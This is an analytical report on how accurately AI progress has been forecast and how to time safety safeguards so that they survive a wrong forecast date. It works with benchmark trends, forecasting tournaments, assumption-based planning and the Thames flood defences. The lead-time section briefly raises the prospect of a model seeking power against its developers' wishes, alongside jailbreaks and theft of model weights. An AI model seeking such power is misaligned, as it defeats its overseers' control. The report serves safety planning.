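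It may have happened already. Naam estimates, from index scores rather than direct measurement, that the leading model on September 1, 2026 has a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. The 50 percent horizon would be longer, which would make Cotra's March guess look better than the November report does. Naam also describes weaker performance at ordinary work, but that wouldn't make the experts' forecast more accurate, because LEAP's question was about METR's benchmark.

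### A model ahead of its trend

Mythos Preview also set off a dispute about how far a single model can depart from a trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack.

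The analysis *How good is Mythos?* uses public data and reaches smaller estimates. It puts Mythos Preview at most a few weeks ahead of trend on cybersecurity, a month or two ahead on many high-quality benchmarks, and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a software test. It argues in part that Mythos Preview roughly ties with GPT-5.5 on comparable cybersecurity tests. That doesn't show Mythos Preview was on trend, because both models could have been ahead of it.

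Anthropic also keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index. Benjamin Todd reads it as showing about six months of progress in 2.2 months, and contrasts this with outside analysts who thought the model was on trend. A reader of Todd's post objected that both conclusions rest on the same Anthropic data. The estimated speedup depends heavily on where the new trend line begins. Anthropic's estimates put recent growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate if the line begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it begins with Opus 4.6. The line from Opus 4.6 rests on so few models that one unusual score can completely change its slope.

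For planning, the cybersecurity result matters more than the overall index. A developer might need a year to build a safeguard against AI-assisted hacking and start exactly a year before the trend is projected to reach the dangerous level. If a model reached that level seven months early, the developer would have only five months to finish. The developer would have seen little sign of the problem in an overall index that stayed close to its trend.

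### Computing power slowed down

Some surprises have been slowdowns. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Someone who had extrapolated the 2023 growth rate of computing power over the next two years would have predicted 36-fold growth, almost six times the roughly sixfold growth that the later rate gives. This is a calculation in hindsight, and no one is known to have made that forecast, but it is a useful warning. The growth rate fell by more than half, even though computing power might seem the safest trend to extrapolate because a few companies buy the chips in large orders that analysts can count.

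The compute used in the largest training runs may also keep growing at the old rate for a while after chip sales slow down, because a developer can give one run a larger share of its chips or let it run for longer.

### Wrong level, wrong growth rate, or no measure left

These misses have different causes and need different remedies. A forecast that starts from the wrong level but has the right growth rate is off by the same factor at every date. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, for example, counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

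An error in the growth rate gets worse with time. If the true doubling time is *D* and the forecaster assumes *D*′, the error after *t* months, counted in doublings, is

*t* · (1/*D* − 1/*D*′).

A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is 3.6 falls behind by 0.135 doublings a month. The forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8 after six months, 3.1 after a year and 9.4 after two years. Mistakes in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and the growth-rate error takes about nine months to exceed that. An accurate, up-to-date starting figure therefore matters most for shorter forecasts, and the growth rate for longer ones.

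Better statistics can't remove most of the uncertainty about the growth rate. Reanalyzing the same data barely changes the doubling time, but it fell by almost half between METR's original report and the November update. The doubling time describes past models fairly precisely but can still be a poor guide to future ones.

Even forecasters who explicitly model changes in the pace of AI progress missed a recent speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the forecast may prove less wrong than it now looks.

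The third problem is that a measure can run out of hard tasks. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of them, its results give a lower bound on its ability but hardly any upper bound. Adding longer tasks helps for a while. METR reports that its January revision reduced the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, the next model's interval was wide again.

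The measure may also mean something different for longer tasks. Planned Obsolescence points out that several people can usually divide up a month-long software project but rarely a one-hour debugging job. An AI that reliably finishes two-week pieces might therefore complete a project of several years, if other AIs can split up the work and keep good records.

One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than by solo working hours. The two measures roughly agree for tasks of up to about 20 hours but could diverge quickly for longer ones. If AI progress is steady in team time, the time horizon in solo hours would then start to grow faster than exponentially, and a forecaster could mistake this for faster progress. Cotra doubts that the work would divide perfectly, since splitting a six-month project into clean pieces might take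 two months.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds much longer tasks. But few people will spend weeks on a task just to time it, so most of the human completion times are estimates. The tasks with measured times no longer test the best models, so forecasters have to rely on estimates to track those models.

### How far ahead extrapolation has worked

These forecasts have worked at most one year ahead, and only for some quantities. On benchmarks with many unsolved tasks left, the median forecast was never off by more than 20 points or about five months. Capable forecasters were off by a factor of about two on revenue and time horizon, which grow exponentially.

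Recent growth has predicted time horizon better than the long-run average. Starting from five hours in November 2025, METR's original doubling time gives 16 hours a year later. Greenblatt's rate for 2025, which was public by then, gives 33 hours, much closer to the working week reported in November 2026. However, this comparison chooses the better rule after the result is known, and the same rule would have failed badly for chip sales in 2023. A planner who uses the latest rate should also work out what happens if it halves or doubles.

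Forecasters have hardly any trend to extrapolate for work that calls for judgment. On METR's evaluation-design task, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the best recent result, which was borderline. A year earlier, every model was clearly below the required standard. According to Faisal, METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

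## How well AI milestones have been forecast

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

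### The 2022 tournament

Four of those questions were about AI performance on particular tests. Three asked how well AI would do on the benchmarks MMLU, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and its logarithmic score (lower is better).

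| Question | Superforecasters | Score | Experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 2.38 | 21.4% | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 2.63 | 25% | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 3.77 | 8.6% | 2.45 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters evidently did better than the other group on other subjects.

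By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Both quantities change continuously, so some of the tournament's trend forecasts were also wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

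Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

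This result supports extrapolation where there is a series of past results to extrapolate from. It is less useful for forecasting a first olympiad gold, because there are no earlier golds to extrapolate from. The no-change rule predicts every year that the event won't happen, so it is correct until the year the event happens.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by July 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10 percent or less and another quarter said 50 percent or more.

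The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems and would do so within a year or a year and a half. The pessimists pointed out that a gifted student can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem. One mathematician on the panel granted that AI could get new results, but only ones that "would be very easy for top working mathematicians."

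Two of the problems were solved within three months in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checkers had verified every step.

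Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that just before the announcement, the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for a proof in about 2035. As recently as July, it had been for the 2040s. Many participants don't keep their forecasts up to date, so active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, but Mowshowitz doubts that they expected one close to 2026.

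Forecasts on other Metaculus questions were similar. In November 2025, the median forecast on a question started by isinlor (2020) was that someone, human or machine, would next solve a Millennium problem in September 2031, with a 25 percent chance of this happening before October 2028. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI to work alone and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median moved later as models improved, from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026. Over the same period, the forecast probability of a date before 2030 fell from 39 to 26.5 percent. Fewer than 20 people had answered, so the shift may reflect who took part.

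*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the Riemann proof as a huge surprise, even though OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts on October 6, each solving a well-known open problem. Alpöge's timeline begins with one of OpenAI's October results and ends with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on November 16, 41 days after the announcement. Someone who revised their forecasts every quarter could easily have missed the whole development.

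P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Traders then raised the market probability that someone would resolve it before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the new price is an overreaction and the old one was too low. A tenfold change after a proof of a different conjecture suggests that traders had little basis for either number.

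### A surprised forecaster can still score well

The wording of the Millennium question may make some of the forecasts more defensible. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay institute accepts a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have needed to appear by the end of 2025, so Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2 percent.

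On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI has already helped to solve two of the problems. The median expert's forecast of 10 percent will then have a near-perfect Brier score of 0.01. The 2030 question can still resolve as "yes", but the two-year wait starts only with publication, and Alpöge released computer code instead of a conventional paper. A safety commitment with the same wording would take effect years after AI gained the ability that was meant to trigger it.

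Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because of Hassabis's statement. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing. A year and a half from January 2025 ended in July 2026, and the first solution came two months later, though from OpenAI. Company leaders have real information from unreleased results, but they also have reasons to promise too much.

### Milestones that came late

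In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States, an estimate that counts only Waymo's trips. The technology worked in some cities by then, but a company expanding its service also needs cars, permits and public tolerance in each new place.

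Forecasters still disagree about how much those requirements slow deployment. The median expert on the panel expected driverless cars to provide 7.3 percent of trips in 2027, which means their share would triple every year. Mayland assumed it would double, because city-by-city regulation would hold back cars that were already good enough, and forecast 2.2 percent for 2027. The two forecasts are closer for 2030, when the median expert expected 20 percent and Mayland expected 17.3 percent.

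Developers' goals for their own research have a different weakness because the developer also decides whether it has met them. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a plan for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

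By that definition the goal was met on time, which is better than most outside forecasts of AI milestones have done. But the definition allows a lot of human help. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. People also still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. A company's goal is also partly a decision, because the company can put more staff and computing power into meeting it. OpenAI now gives March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher.

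### Scoring "AI 2027"

The scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superhuman AI by the end of 2027. It predicts both quantities and events that can be scored. Its writers graded it in mid-2026 and found that the quantities they track had progressed at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, a development the scenario places 12 months after publication would arrive after 16 months, and one it places at 24 months would arrive after 32.

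The scenario's record on events is more mixed. Its chapter for early 2026 is about the automation of coding, which did become the main story of those months. It also puts leading Chinese companies about six months behind the American ones, and the writers later estimated a gap of about four months. Their largest errors were about how governments and the public would react. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026. That had not happened by then, and public concern about AI had grown much less than the writers expected.

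Progress slower than a scenario does not by itself show that its writers were wrong, because a scenario is not the same as a median forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, at one point had a median date for AGI of around 2031, according to the Epoch AI report *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and five that she thought it had about a 20 percent chance of managing. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her assessment of the tasks as of August 13.

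| Field | 80 percent task | By August | 20 percent task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
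| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

If AI reaches no more milestones by the end of December and the mathematics paper counts, the average Brier score will be 0.22. If AI also reaches the party and short film milestones, the score will be 0.10. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used only these two probabilities would expect 0.16, so Cotra's milestone forecasts were reasonable. Cotra's forecast of the time horizon trend, made the same month, was too low by a factor of about two.

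Ten tasks is a small sample, and several of the verdicts are debatable. AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures by August, but critics doubted the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided. Nobody had documented a birthday party planned entirely by AI, perhaps because AI couldn't do it or because nobody had gone to the trouble. Cotra also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so the list may overstate progress on vaguer work.

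Cotra estimates that, overall, AI reached these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. The wedding is the clearest failure, which Cotra attributes to the models' poor reliability and judgment. Lack of demand doesn't explain it, since there is a ready market for such a service.

### The same trends, with AGI dates decades apart

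Forecasts of AGI vary far more than forecasts of the trends leading up to it. In its spring 2026 survey of the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of human professionals on nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

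Yet the same groups' median forecasts for the time horizon at the end of 2026 were almost identical. Uncertainty about what time horizon AGI requires can't explain the wide range for AGI either. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would double about 45 times in the 26 years between 2039 and 2065, growing by a factor of more than 20 trillion. Anyone with a range that wide must think that the trend may slow drastically or that it measures something other than progress toward AGI.

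Two well-known forecasters disagree about the second possibility. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away, while Lifland's date is around 2031. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress toward human-level AI. Two people can therefore agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and next year's scores will do little to resolve that disagreement.

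In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, accuracy also did not distinguish respondents who gave early dates for human-level machines from those who gave late ones. A government would therefore have no good way to choose an AGI date by relying on the forecasters who had done best so far.

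Experts also disagree about the next few years. When Murphy and colleagues asked experts in 2025 what AI would look like in 2030, they gave an average probability of 28 percent to a scenario in which progress stalls near its current level, and 23 percent to one in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts across the survey's questions to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

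### Are trends really easier to forecast?

Forecasts of breakthroughs seem much less reliable than forecasts of benchmarks partly because people remember misses, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and forget the hundreds of events that forecasters correctly said would not happen. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters mostly scored well when they gave low probabilities to unlikely events. But this record offers developers little reassurance, because they need safeguards that work when an unlikely event does happen.

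The Riemann result is also a fairer test of forecasts than a surprising theorem that nobody had thought to ask about, because it is less likely to have been picked in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Scoring also makes milestone forecasts look worse. A benchmark forecast that is off by ten points seems like a near miss, while a 2 percent chance given to something that happened looks like a blunder. The tournament allows a rough comparison because the same people gave probabilities for both kinds of question. Superforecasters averaged a logarithmic score (lower is better) of 2.2 on the three benchmarks and 3.8 on the olympiad, and experts averaged 1.3 and 2.5. Both groups did worse on the milestone, but it was only one question,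 and the benchmark scores also depend on how finely the organizers divided the range of possible results.

The choice of forecaster mattered about as much as the type of question. Experts gave the milestone of olympiad gold an 8.6 percent chance. In 2022, superforecasters gave about the same chance to the actual results on two benchmark trends, MATH and MMLU, so a planner relying on either group's forecast would have been about equally surprised.

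The forecasts also covered different lengths of time. The 2025 benchmark forecasts covered one year, which limits how much a score can change. The olympiad forecast covered three years, and the Riemann question had no fixed end date, so its forecast date could be wrong by a decade. Forecast dates for trends can also be wrong by years, and the panel's date for an eight-hour time horizon may be. Conversely, Cotra's milestone forecasts covered only one year and were reasonably accurate.

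Over longer periods, forecasters have missed trends in AI's inputs as well as its abilities. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year and experts by 6 to 20 percent, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 percent. Over three years, spending would grow at most 1.4-fold at the superforecasters' rates and 2.4- to 7-fold at Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, but the forecasts differ widely for a quantity that companies can plan and analysts can track.

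Trends are therefore easier to forecast than milestones mainly when the forecast looks about a year ahead and the average being forecast still has room to rise. In those conditions, forecasts that extend recent growth have been off by months, and it is hard to do better. There is little evidence that trends are easier to forecast three years ahead, and forecasters have badly missed both trends and milestones at that range. Some milestones can also be forecast a year ahead, especially when they involve a known test that models are already close to passing. Past forecasts give no reason to rely on a predicted date for AGI or for a result with no precedent.

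Forecasters' errors have been more consistent in direction than in size. When they misjudged AI capabilities, they mostly expected them too late, as with the tournament's four tests, the Riemann hypothesis and the time horizon, though there are exceptions such as SWE-Bench Verified in 2025. The developments they expected too early more often depended on factories, regulators, governments or the public, as with driverless cars and the politics of "AI 2027". A model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a weapon is closer to the first group, although using it to cause harm may still depend on slower physical steps.

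## What a plan needs in order to survive a wrong date

For a safety plan to survive a wrong date, its safeguards must work before the danger arrives, for every milestone date consistent with the trend, and its cost must stay acceptable if the danger comes late. A company could easily meet only the first condition by building every conceivable safeguard today, or only the second by building none.

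Suppose the danger could arrive at any time between *T*early and *T*late, and a safeguard has a lead time of τ. Work that starts at time *S* meets the first condition if *S* + τ is no later than *T*early. The finished safeguard may then go unused for as long as *T*late − *S* − τ.

For example, if the planner can't rule out a doubling time of 3.6 months or one of seven months, an AI able to complete a substantial research project unaided could be anywhere from 12 to 49 months away. Work on a safeguard that takes a year to build has to start now, and the plan will survive only if somebody is willing to pay to maintain the safeguard for the three years or so that may pass before anyone needs it.

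A safeguard timed to be ready on the median forecast date would be late half the time even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated, though planning for the most likely date would take fewer resources. There may also be no agreed probabilities. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines deep uncertainty, which describes AGI forecasting well, as a situation where the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, the likelihood of future events or the best model for relating actions to consequences.

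A plan that covers every date consistent with the trend still leaves out some imaginable dates. The planner has to choose a range of doubling times and a range of dangerous levels, and should publish both so that others can object to them.

### The assumptions a plan rests on

The US Army faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when it tried to plan up to 30 years ahead. Its planners first extended current trends into a likely future world. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argue that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain, and propose starting from the plan's own assumptions instead. The dangerous assumptions are those that Dewar, in a 2002 book of the same title, calls both "load-bearing", because the plan's success rests heavily on them, and vulnerable, because future events could overturn them.

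Dewar's everyday example is a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan can't work without the guest, so the assumption that the guest will be available is load-bearing. That assumption is vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly secure if it is for a spouse's birthday.

The method produces three things for each dangerous assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption weakening. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to the repair shop before the dinner is a shaping action, and joining an auto club that rescues stranded drivers is a hedging action.

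A developer that schedules a safeguard for the end of 2027 is assuming that the dangerous ability will arrive later than that, that the work will finish on time, and that its tests measure the ability that matters. If any of these assumptions failed, the plan would have to change. The first is clearly vulnerable because it depends on the doubling time of time horizons, which has already fallen by almost half. Two record-setting models in a row well above the expected line would be a signpost that this assumption was failing. The company could slow its own training runs to help keep the assumption true, which would be a shaping action. As a hedging action, it could design stronger security into its next data center before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

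Good signposts are hard to find. Dewar and colleagues want them to be unambiguous and difficult to fake, and the Army's planners found better ones for technology than for politics. They knew roughly how long a rival would need to field a weapon that could defeat American long-range missiles after demonstrating it. But they couldn't name a single event that would clearly show the United Nations taking over the Army's role as the world's peacekeeper.

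Dewar and colleagues also give a rule for deciding what can wait. The planner can wait for a signpost if it will appear early enough to complete the action. If there will be no warning, the planner can wait only if the action would still be quick enough after the assumption has failed. The planner should consider taking all other actions now. For example, a signpost that appears six months before the danger is no use for a safeguard that takes a year.

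### A flood plan with fixed heights and movable dates

London's flood defenses show how a plan can depend on a measured level instead of a date. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates, works with some 330 kilometers of walls, embankments and smaller barriers to keep North Sea storm tides out of the city. The Environment Agency's 2012 plan for the whole system runs to the end of the century. For each upgrade, the planners estimated the water level that would make it necessary and how long it would take to build, then worked back to the point when someone would have to decide.

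One of these thresholds concerns the defenses downstream of the barrier. According to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), it is reached when the water level at Southend-on-Sea that has a 0.1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year rises to 5.24 meters above the national reference level. The plan originally gave 2040 as the deadline for raising those defenses, but that date is only an estimate of when the threshold will be reached.

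According to the Environment Agency's ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency keeps the required heights at each review and changes only the dates for reaching them. Sea level at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimeters a year from 1911 to 2018, but by about 3.6 millimeters a year from 1990 to 2018. The agency also found that its starting figures needed correcting. New estimates of current water levels pointed to an earlier deadline upstream of the barrier and possibly a later one downstream, regardless of how fast the sea was rising.

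The deadline for upgrading the upstream defenses later moved from 2065 to 2050, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency will now choose a replacement or upgrade for the Thames Barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, but it still has to be working by 2070. That leaves 30 years for the work instead of 20. GIZ (2024), the German development agency, gives a lead time of 20 to 30 years for a major change to these defenses, so the schedule now allows for the longest lead time in that range instead of the shortest.

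The plan includes regular reviews of its own schedule. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes checks on the estuary every five years and a full update of the plan every ten. Until 2035 the agency mostly maintains existing defenses and plans the upgrades, which is fairly cheap and doesn't commit it to a particular barrier design.

Even so, the barrier may need replacing sooner than the plan assumed. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed officials expect that it may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Frequent closures have worn it out faster than expected and interfered with repairs. If the officials are right, a decision in 2040 followed by 20 to 30 years of work would deliver the new barrier just in time at best and 20 years late at worst.

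The plan therefore depended on assumptions about the barrier's own condition as well as sea level. The agency did monitor the barrier's condition, but the number of closures varies so much from year to year that the 2021 review found no statistically significant increase. Most years had five closures or fewer, and one had 50. Cloke, a critic of the plan quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, objects to its "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that London took 31 years to build the present barrier after the flood of 1953.

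### How far below the danger to act

The safety margin for sea level is easy to calculate. At 3.6 millimeters a year, the sea rises 11 centimeters during 30 years of construction. If extreme water levels rise by the same amount, a project that must be finished when they reach 5.24 meters has to begin when they reach about 5.13. At the older rate of 1.4 millimeters a year, a margin of 4 centimeters would have been enough.

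Measures such as time horizon grow by a constant factor, so the margin has to be a factor too. Suppose danger begins at a level *L*, the doubling time is *D*, and the developer tests its models at intervals of *c*. A model may pass the trigger level just after a test, in which case the developer won't find out until the next one. During that delay, the level grows by a factor of 2^(*c*/*D*). While the developer builds the safeguard, it grows by another 2^(τ/*D*). A new model may also jump ahead of the trend by a factor *J*. To be safe, all of this growth has to fit between the trigger level *A* and the dangerous level:

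*A* · *J* · 2^((τ + *c*)/*D*) = *L*.

Solving for the trigger level gives

*A* = *L*/(*J* · 2^((τ + *c*)/*D*)).

With a lead time of 12 months, a test every three months and no jumps (*J* = 1), the margin has to cover 15 months of growth. If the doubling time is seven months, that is 2.1 doublings, so the developer should start work at about *L*/4.4. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, it is 4.2 doublings, and the developer should start at about *L*/18.

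If a developer sets its trigger for the slower pace but progress follows the faster one, the 2.1 doublings take 7.7 months instead of 15. Up to three of those months may pass before the next test, leaving as little as 4.7 months for work that takes 12. The safeguard would arrive between four and seven months late.

If the time horizon is the measure and danger begins at a working month (167 hours), the trigger is 38 hours at the slower pace and 9 hours at the faster one. The best models were at roughly 40 hours in November 2026, so they have already passed both triggers. If danger begins at a working year (2,000 hours), the triggers are 453 and 111 hours, and models would reach the lower one in about five months at the recent pace of growth.

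A jump factor of 2 halves the trigger level, to *L*/8.8 or *L*/36. This lengthens the warning by one doubling time, which is seven months at the slower pace and 3.6 months at the faster one. Whether this is enough depends on the ability. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity. That lead corresponds to a jump of 2 if the doubling time is seven months, but 3.8 if it is 3.6 months. To absorb such a lead at the faster pace, a developer would have to start at about *L*/69.

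Measurement errors have the same effect as jumps. Even after the January revision, METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, so a model measured exactly at the trigger may be at more than twice the trigger level.

The formula also works only if the doubling time stays constant while the developer builds the safeguard. If it starts at 3.6 months and shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling, 15 months of progress multiplies the level by 45 instead of 18, so the trigger should be *L*/45. Re-estimating the doubling time after each new model helps with later safeguards, but the developer can't recover time already lost on one under construction.

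### How long safeguards take

These examples assume a 12-month lead time, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. The table shows what to divide *L* by for three lead times, with a test every three months.

| Lead time | *D* = 7 months, no jump | *D* = 7 months, *J* = 2 | *D* = 3.6 months, no jump | *D* = 3.6 months, *J* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 11 |
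| 12 months | 4.4 | 8.8 | 18 | 36 |
| 24 months | 14.5 | 29 | 181 | 362 |

At the faster pace, a developer that needs two years instead of one has to start when models are ten times further below the dangerous level, *L*. Even if *L* is as high as 2,000 hours, the two-year starting point of *L*/181 is 11 hours, which the leading model had probably passed by February 2026.

Lead times for AI safeguards are hard to estimate. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky names three safeguards that could need long preparation. The first, protecting model weights from determined thieves who may have help from insiders, could take "a lot of advance planning and capacity building." The second is resistance to jailbreaks. The third is assurance that a model won't seek power against its developers' wishes, which Karnofsky thought it unclear how or when anyone would achieve.

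For weight security, the answer depends on who is trying to steal the weights. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes a widely used scale from RAND. Its lower levels correspond to normal commercial practice, a middle level should stop hacking groups that don't work for a state, and the highest levels are meant to stop states. Painter, who is policy director at METR, gives no timeline in months for any level and reports a debate about whether the highest levels are possible and how long a company could hold out against a state.

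The size of the company matters too. A firm with fewer than 30 people can do frontier research, but Painter recounts a warning that such a firm might have to stop its other work and put the entire team on security. A large developer could hire specialists instead, but that also takes time.

Even experienced builders underestimate lead times. In 2023 the Environment Agency raised the time it allowed for planning its downstream flood defenses from five years to between 10 and 15. Walls and embankments are old technology, and the agency had maintained them for decades. A developer that has never secured a data center against a foreign intelligence service should expect its first estimate to be at least as far off.

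Shortening the lead time is therefore one of the most useful things a developer can do. At the faster pace, cutting it from 12 months to six moves the trigger from *L*/18 to *L*/5.7, while testing monthly instead of quarterly moves it only to *L*/12. Hedging actions, such as choosing suppliers, hiring a core team and rehearsing the work, can provide much of this reduction. They cost far less than the finished safeguard and are useful whichever date is right.

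### False alarms and late safeguards

A low trigger makes a safeguard less likely to be late, but it also makes the developer more likely to build one that isn't needed. If a developer sets its trigger for a doubling time of 3.6 months and doubling actually takes seven, it gets 29 months of warning and the safeguard is ready 14 to 17 months before it is needed.

How much of this waste is worth accepting depends on what lateness costs. Suppose it costs *k* a month to keep a finished safeguard running, and each month of danger without it costs *h* in expected damage. Having the safeguard ready a month earlier wastes *k* if the danger comes later and saves *h* if the danger comes first. If *F* is the probability that the danger comes first, the two balance when *F* · *h* = (1 − *F*) · *k*, or

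*F* = *k*/(*h* + *k*).

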